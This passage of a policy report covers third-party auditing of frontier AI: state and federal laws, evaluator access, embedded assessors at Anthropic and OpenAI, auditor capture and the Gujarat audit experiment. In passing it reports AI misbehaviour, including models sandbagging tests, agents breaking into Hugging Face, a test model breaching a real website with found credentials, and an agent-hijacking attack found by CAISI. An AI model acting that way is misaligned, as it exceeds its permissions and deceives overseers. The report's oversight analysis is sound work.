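SB 813 expressly makes hiring an IVO voluntary for developers. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the report need not include its findings on any model. The law will therefore do little to replace the public test results that CAISI stopped releasing.

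A more ambitious version of the bill, from June 2026, would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, some for meeting the minimum legal requirements and others for going well beyond them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations opposed this scheme even though it was voluntary. The enacted law has no commission and does not require anyone to write standards for models. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so California will judge whether an evaluator is competent without deciding how safe a model has to be.

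A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the state from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measured how well a model could hack might not have to register.

Registration requires much less than designation as an IVO. Auditors submit information about their services and methods, which the state posts online with a notice that it does not endorse the auditors. They must tell clients what they were unable to assess, keep their records for 10 years and refuse to audit their own work. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, though it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed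 accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's rules, and their existing state board investigates complaints about them.

Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors who go to work for their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. KPMG's hiring of inspectors from the accounting oversight board shows why the longer ban was worth keeping.

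### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only state that makes developers pay for an outside audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July, as similar to earlier laws in California and New York apart from the audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits do not begin until 2028.

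The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that later meets both conditions for the first time has 90 days before the requirement applies. The computing threshold is easy to check but may miss some dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

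Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model's escape from human control. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and describes how it will respond when a model reaches one.

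The auditor then checks whether the developer has followed the framework and met the Act's other publication duties, but does not have to test a model. A developer with a lax framework could get a clean report by following it, the same weakness as in ISO's management standard. The developer chooses its auditor, and no state agency licenses these auditors. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

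The rules on publication are better. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must describe any serious departure from the requirements. But the developer makes the redactions, and the bill does not clearly entitle officials to see the full version, so they may have trouble judging whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

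The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur these penalties by skipping the audit, failing to follow its framework or misleading the public about it. A first penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent. Still, unlike the White House accord, the Act connects a private auditor's findings to a public official who can act on them.

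Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Act expressly bars private lawsuits over violations, as New York's law does. But the engrossed bill preserves people's rights under other laws, so an injured person could still sue for negligence after a clean audit.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's law lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a trial. The Connecticut General Assembly passed it in May 2026 as part of a much larger bill, now *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The section on IVOs takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the trial ends on 31 March 2031.

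Kalkar and colleagues describe these IVOs as checking AI systems against risk standards set by the state. The bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a larger role for the evaluators. Each applicant must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements, targets and a plan for checking that models continue to meet them. The department can reject an applicant whose proposal is too lenient, but it will need enough expertise to recognise the problem. A pilot suits this approach because a research institute will evaluate the results and make recommendations. But if the five IVOs choose different definitions, their certificates will be hard to compare.

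Virginia legislators considered a system for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) in early 2026 (Virginia Public Access Project, *HB797*, 2026), but then asked a legislative commission to study one instead. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) set a deadline of 1 November for the report. The commission was to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist and which agency could license IVOs. It received $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), which is enough to review existing research but not to do much testing.

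In Ohio, a bill introduced in December 2025 would let the attorney general license IVOs, which would then choose the risks they assess.

| Law | Who must undergo a check | Who does the checking | Dates | Penalties | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs designated by the state | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | IVOs can lose their designation | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
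| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the law regulates auditors | Registered auditors | From 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | A qualified outsider chosen by the developer | From 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No private lawsuits under the Act; no protection for audited companies |
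| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five approved IVOs | October 2027 to March 2031 | None for developers that stay out | "Evidentiary support" for verified companies |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Nobody yet | Study due 1 November 2026 | None | None |

### What a certificate is worth in court

A voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join. The sponsors of SB 813 first offered protection from lawsuits, but successive versions of the bill reduced that protection.

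The first AI version of SB 813 made certification an affirmative defence. If a certified AI agent damaged a factory and the owner sued the agent's developer for negligence, the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the agent's certificate was valid when the damage happened. This defence would have worked even if the owner proved that the developer had been careless.

The next version created a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the owner produced enough evidence that it hadn't. That is weaker protection, and perhaps weaker than it sounds, because someone suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would have mattered most if judges had required unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

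Under the law as enacted, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit against the developer. A jury can consider it and still find against the developer. Courts would probably have allowed such evidence without the new law, since following accepted safety practices usually bears on whether a company was careful. The wording covers any audit that was performed, even one the developer failed. A plaintiff could therefore use a bad audit against the developer, which might discourage a company worried about the result from ordering one.

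Connecticut's "evidentiary support" appears to be a similar reward, though Kalkar and colleagues do not explain how much weight a court must give it.

There is a serious argument for stronger legal protection. Evaluations cost money and can reveal embarrassing problems, so developers have little reason to volunteer for one if the certificate does nothing for them. Protection costs the state almost nothing, and a specialist evaluator may judge AI safety better than a jury. If protection persuaded many developers to fix problems before release, fewer people might be injured and need to sue.

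This depends on the certificate being hard to get. If every IVO's certificate brought the same protection, developers would have another reason to choose a lenient IVO. If certification had been a complete defence, the victims of Federal Pacific and PIP could have lost their claims against those manufacturers because the manufacturers had fooled their certifiers.

At present, a full defence would therefore shield developers from liability more than it would improve safety. A narrower presumption might be reasonable if it covered only the version and risks that the IVO had tested, and if developers who hid evidence lost it. Illinois takes the simpler approach of making audits compulsory, which removes the need to reward companies for having them.

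### Federal proposals as of December 2026

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June, was the federal proposal that relied most openly on IVOs. CAISI would have licensed IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. A developer would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored its advice, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The draft also authorised $100 million for CAISI, compared with about $15 million in 2026, which includes half of a two-year loan.

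Kalkar and colleagues add that the draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators need some protection, or they may be afraid to report bad news about a rich company. But this clause would also have protected an IVO that carelessly certified a dangerous model. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws as well. Most Democrats thought that provision was too broad, and Transformer reported in the summer that it had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

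By 4 December, attention had moved to three other proposals, none of which had become law. The same site's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue.

The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have required very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. The revised version would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have to judge models without a federal standard for passing.

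Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private evaluators could supply evidence for that decision but could not make it. This arrangement is close to the one most likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Several private evaluators have recently begun doing this job under agreements with developers. The draft would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, which is nearly the reverse of SB 813's original offer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so the Illinois audits would begin first even if Congress passed it immediately.

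The California committee's analysis describes a framework Anthropic published in June, which would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the public version left out too much. That would correct the main weakness in Illinois's publication rules. But Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would allow the government to act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake. A developer could therefore leave a serious flaw unrepaired after an evaluator found it, if the risk was well below that threshold.

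### Other countries

Few other governments require outside checks of AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, so by default developers assess their own. Like CAISI, almost all of the official evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on their findings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) similarly found that most of 24 countries were better at setting up institutions than at evaluating AI or verifying compliance. Most of these governments have no frontier developer within their borders, so they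 will depend heavily on what American evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

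## Access to frontier models

An evaluator can only judge what a developer lets it see. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can test how the released product behaves, but evidence of how an earlier version behaved in training is on OpenAI's computers. Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely decide what evaluators examine and what the public hears about it.

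### What each kind of access can show

With an ordinary account, an evaluator can test whether the public version of a model refuses dangerous requests and how easily someone can trick it into answering. The developer cannot edit the results. But a refusal to answer a question about viruses doesn't show whether the model could answer it.

To test what a model can do if its safeguards fail, an evaluator needs a version without them. Developers call this version "helpful-only" because it answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving models with and without safeguards to testers in hacking and biology. Comparing the two versions shows how much the public's safety depends on the safeguards working.

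A low score from a helpful-only model is still ambiguous, because the model may have detected the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Some of OpenAI's testers could look for sandbagging in the reasoning the model wrote before it answered.

Testing only the finished model misses problems that start earlier. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, makes this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with saved versions of the model from different stages of training, and records of what the training rewarded, can work out when a bad behaviour began and whether the developer encouraged it.

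Developers also use models internally before releasing them. During that time, a badly trained model could start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored them. An evaluator with this access can assess the danger from current internal use as well as the danger from release.

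Some conclusions are about the company more than the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and what staff do after an alarm. Evaluators need documents and interviews to reach these conclusions. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews are especially useful because they can reveal documents that an evaluator would not know to request.

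### Assurance levels and AEF-1

Two evaluators can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

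A high assurance level means the auditor has good grounds for the conclusion, not that the model is safe. An AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a company's safeguards are poor. Buyers might easily misread the number as a safety grade, so any certificate should state the finding before the level.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum terms for evaluators' access, their independence and what they can tell the public. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can see whether it had a fair chance to find problems. An evaluator can also cite the standard when it turns down a bad offer. The standard alone gives evaluators little bargaining power, because a developer can hire another evaluator who accepts worse terms. SAFA could give them more by refusing to recognise any test that did not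 meet AEF-1.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like" access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Outside evaluators who work inside a company like this are called embedded assessors. Six METR employees use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

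The first results came out on 5 November and showed how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a concern because models that help build better models could improve faster than anyone can check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

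The access still changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

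METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

Outsiders must still take METR's word for a good deal. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to relying on judgments that outsiders cannot inspect while the science of losing control of AI is so immature, because nobody can develop safety standards that way. This objection is strong against redacting methods and test results, but weaker against redacting details such as how much computing power a company used, which could help a rival and which most readers do not need.

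### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | Subject | Team and duration | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
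| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, starting with AI's effect on the pace of research | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
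| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further study of its monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
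| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Publishes as the work progresses | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The pilots give assessors deep access in a few areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms from OpenAI that let METR set its own priorities within one very large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, evaluations and internal use. But all four subjects concern model misbehavior or the systems for catching it. None of the assessors is checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, which is a large part of CAISI's remit.

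Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

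Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction is reasonable because employees can be wrong, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence from whistleblowers. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to justify. Transluce will test at least one such model, and if it were the most deceptive of the group, readers would not find out from the report. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's managers will see them.

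These terms are still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier contracts. According to excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers needed written approval to publish and had to keep the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract confidential. A tester who found a serious danger in a model that OpenAI never released would have needed permission to tell the public.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public. A short delay in publication is normal when researchers find security flaws, but it needs a fixed limit, or a company could keep a finding out of the news until after a product launch.

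Transluce's published terms do not specify whether OpenAI can end the pilot early. OpenAI may never need to do so, because the pilot lasts only six weeks and the details of a follow-up planned for early 2027 are not final. No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to keep embedded assessors.

Outside tests before a release can be very rushed. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators can learn about a model and demanded results so fast that evaluators struggled to reach a confident conclusion. A few days may be enough to find a serious problem, but finding nothing in that time is weak evidence that a model is safe.

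### What private testers lack

Even a private evaluator with staff inside every AI company would lack some things that a government has, most importantly classified knowledge of where real weapons programmes and hackers get stuck.

Private testers' lack of access to government secrets matters most for nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as secret wherever it originates, so a private tester who got a model to produce a working design could end up with material it had no right to possess. The lack of access matters less for biology, where scientists have published much of the relevant knowledge and SecureBio has built a respected virology test without government secrets. It hardly matters for studies of deception by models, such as those at OpenAI.

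In the United States, a private body can get security clearances only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for work that needs secret information. SAFA would therefore need a government partner. The partner could also keep the secrets and run SAFA's tests in its own laboratory, or have cleared experts write harmless questions that require the same skills as the dangerous ones. Either method would let SAFA draw some benefit from classified knowledge without its staff seeing the secrets, but SAFA could not fully check the results.

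CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute can both employ cleared staff and consult their countries' security agencies, but neither can demand documents from a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements, and the institutes' results depended on close cooperation. CAISI found an attack, successful about half the time, that could take over an OpenAI agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the British institute probed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with specially configured systems and roughly weekly meetings.

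Taking over the agent did not obviously require secret knowledge, so a good private team with the same access might have found the flaw. The British work would be harder to replace if the testers drew on classified advice about which biological requests matter most.

A private body may find it easier to get the power to demand documents than to get classified knowledge. FINRA can get records from brokers because they are legally required to join and its rules require members to provide them. SAFA could write a similar duty into its membership agreement without any new law. But a member with something serious to hide could leave, and SAFA would have no power over companies that never joined. Only a legislature could give an AI tester the subpoena power that the SEC used against Nasdaq's dealers.

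### The developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Every additional person or computer with access to a model's weights gives a thief another opportunity, and evaluators are attractive targets because they work with several developers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

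Tests can also cause damage. In an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, a mistake in the set-up gave an OpenAI model internet access, and the model broke into a real website. OpenAI reported that the model also found and used login details for the site. Irregular paused the evaluations and told other AI companies about related incidents in the same environment. A developer could reasonably refuse to give a helpful-only model to a tester whose systems might fail to contain it.

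Trade secrets are a more doubtful reason for redacting a report, because almost anything about a model could help a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose money if a rival copied a training method. But a company can also claim trade secrecy to hide a bad result, and the public cannot tell from the redacted page whether it has done so.

### Secure test sites and an access arbitrator

Having auditors work on the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft, since the model never leaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could also summarise records that are too sensitive to share, although auditors would need a way to check the summary.

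When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's equipment, the developer may be able to watch. METR uses Anthropic's equipment, and OpenAI supplies Transluce's devices. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators need privacy too, and considers cryptography and special hardware as solutions. For example, a sealed computer could accept the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, run the test, and release only the score. Hassabis's plan for tests that developers have never seen would need something like this.

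A neutral site run by a government laboratory would be simpler and could also handle classified questions. It would still need to be strictly separated from the internet, as Irregular's mistake shows, and have enough computing power to run the largest models.

Evaluators working at secure sites can still disagree with developers about what they may see or publish. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. That is much better than relying on one manager, but the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

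An outside arbitrator would be more convincing. If OpenAI wanted to redact a passage, the arbitrator could read it in private and decide within perhaps ten days whether it revealed a secret or was merely embarrassing. Judges do much the same when a company claims that evidence contains trade secrets. The arbitrator could also rule on requests for documents. Developers would have to agree in advance to accept the decisions, and the evaluator could publicly report any refusal to comply. SAFA would be poorly placed to appoint the arbitrator, because its founders would be parties to many of the disputes.

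### An example: biological risk at three levels of access

Suppose a developer says that its new model would give a novice little help in making a dangerous virus, and an evaluator wants to check.

An evaluator with only a public account might try 300 ways to get past a model's safeguards and be refused every time. This is decent evidence that casual misuse would fail. But 300 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1% per attempt, and at that rate, someone who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker might know a trick that the evaluator never tried. The evaluator would also have learned almost nothing about how much knowledge the model contains.

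Next, the developer provides a helpful-only version and lets the evaluator read its reasoning. The evaluator gives it a virology test and asks biologists to try realistic projects, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. If the model solves laboratory problems that most of the biologists cannot, its safety depends on the safeguards and on preventing theft of the weights. If it does badly and its reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging, the developer's claim looks more plausible.

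The evaluator still could not be sure that a novice would fail. Someone who has never handled cells may need more than good written advice, and a persistent person may get useful help even from a mediocre model. A controlled trial in which novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model would provide better evidence. Extra training could also make the model more dangerous. OpenAI tried such training on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and asked outsiders to review the method because few of them had the equipment to repeat it.

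Finally, the evaluator works inside the company for three months. It might discover that the monitoring system covers the chat product but misses some business customers, or that dozens of employees can use the helpful-only version without anyone checking why. It can compare the version it tested with the one going on sale and ask staff about worrying results the company left out of its report. It could then judge whether the safeguards work in practice, which it could not learn by questioning the model.

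Even then, a private standards body could not rule out that the company had hidden something. It also could not know whether the model's best advice solved a problem that had stopped a real weapons programme. To find out, it would have to give the transcripts to a government expert with a security clearance, who might not be allowed to share the answer.

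## Who pays the evaluator, and how industry can capture it

An evaluator with access to an AI company's offices and systems may still write a lenient report because it wants next year's contract or because its staff hope to work for the company one day. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. It seldom requires a bribe, and the people involved may not notice it.

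AI companies could capture their evaluators by paying them, by controlling the rules they work under, or by exchanging staff with them. Evaluators may also share the companies' beliefs about which risks matter.

### Evidence of capture in AI

Money has the most influence when a developer chooses its own evaluator, as happens in nearly every current arrangement. Developers can also influence evaluators by controlling access to their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need to sell evaluations to survive, but it can study Anthropic's unreleased models only while Anthropic gives it access. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard on access and independence, cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators.

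The main worry about SAFA is that its three founders would decide who is qualified to audit them. Evaluators also write rules that affect their own business. AEF-1, for example, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 evaluation organisations. Employees of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions worked with Brundage and colleagues on their plan for frontier audits, and all four organisations could gain from more auditing. The plan does include an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation.

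Staff move easily among developers, evaluators and the charities that fund them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed AI work at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Former employees can be good evaluators because they know where a company's problems are likely to be. An evaluator who hopes the company will hire them next is more worrying, and Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction. California dropped a 12-month waiting period from its bill on AI auditors before passing it into law.

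Friendships can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside, and concludes that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic. That conclusion goes too far, since METR has said publicly that Anthropic's models may have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, but disclosing the friendships does not remove them.

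Some critics argue that evaluators have come to share the same beliefs. Bak-Coleman writes that many of the Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and gives high priority to catastrophic AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues call the danger "ideological capture" and say that nobody has a good way to detect it, whereas disclosure and recusal can deal with many financial conflicts.

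Evaluators who share beliefs may overlook the same things, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. They are not necessarily lenient, since someone who fears a rogue model may test for one more strictly than a regulator would. The critics have shown common funders and careers, but not that these evaluators reach different conclusions from outsiders given the same evidence. A developer could test this by giving the same records to two teams with different backgrounds and publishing both reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly asks companies to use several evaluators who have differing viewpoints and are free to say where they disagree.

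### When leniency pays

In a simple model, an evaluator gains by going easy on a client when F is greater than p × L. Here F is the future profit that a lenient report protects, p is the chance that somebody exposes the report as lenient, and L is the loss the evaluator would suffer if that happened.

A hypothetical evaluator earns $4 million a year in profit from one developer and expects the work to last another five years, for a total of $20 million. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 60 percentage points, so a soft report protects an expected $12 million. The evaluator would lose $50 million if its leniency were exposed, but the chance of that is only 10%, so the expected loss is $5 million. Leniency therefore leaves the evaluator with an expected gain of $7 million.

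If a public fund assigns the evaluator and the developer has no say, a lenient report no longer protects the evaluator's fees, so even a small chance of exposure makes honest reporting the better choice. The table adds two more cases, also with invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Profit protected by a soft report | Expected loss from exposure | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | $12 million | $5 million (10% of $50 million) | Yes |
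| Fund assigns the evaluator | None | $5 million | No |
| Fund assigns, but the evaluator also sells the developer consulting worth $40 million in profit, and a harsh report adds a 20% chance of losing it | $8 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Developer chooses, but random rechecks raise the chance of exposure to 40% | $12 million | $20 million | No |

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer fails if the evaluator and developer do enough other business together. Rechecking the evaluator's work can succeed even when the developer still chooses, as long as getting caught misreporting would cost the evaluator a lot of money. A small nonprofit may not have enough to lose, because one with $10 million in the bank cannot lose $50 million.

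The model leaves out shared beliefs. An evaluator who sincerely agrees with the developer that a risk is remote will write a reassuring report no matter who assigns the work.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on changing who assigns an auditor comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

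The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. They left 240 under the old system and changed several things at once for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

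Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (fine dust), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the law. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

Auditors who worked in both groups during the experiment reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. This suggests the new incentives mattered more than finding more honest auditors.

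Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants, which had most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central payment or the repeat checks. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant.

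### What an AI scheme could copy

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy, since a fund can pay evaluators whether there are six developers or 600. Random assignment would be harder because perhaps only two or three private teams can properly test a model for help with viruses, and conflicts of interest might rule out one of them. A developer could then guess which team it would get and try to win its favor in advance. The fund could still rotate the work among qualified teams and train new ones to make future assignments less predictable.

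Repeat checks may suit AI better than factories. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save the exact version of a model that the first team tested. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on that version. Because a model's answers vary, the scheme's rules would have to set in advance how large a gap between the two scores triggers an investigation. Repeating interviews with staff would be less useful, because the staff would already know the questions.

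A bonus for accuracy would make sense for tests with repeatable scores. It would be risky for judgments such as whether a company's safety culture is adequate, because the first team could earn the bonus by predicting the second team's judgment. Someone also needs to act on the results of repeat checks. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator with power over the plants, but most AI evaluators report mainly to the developer and the public.

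### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. They are the best-known example of issuer-pays, an arrangement in which the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for their ratings until the early 1970s, when they began charging the borrowers.

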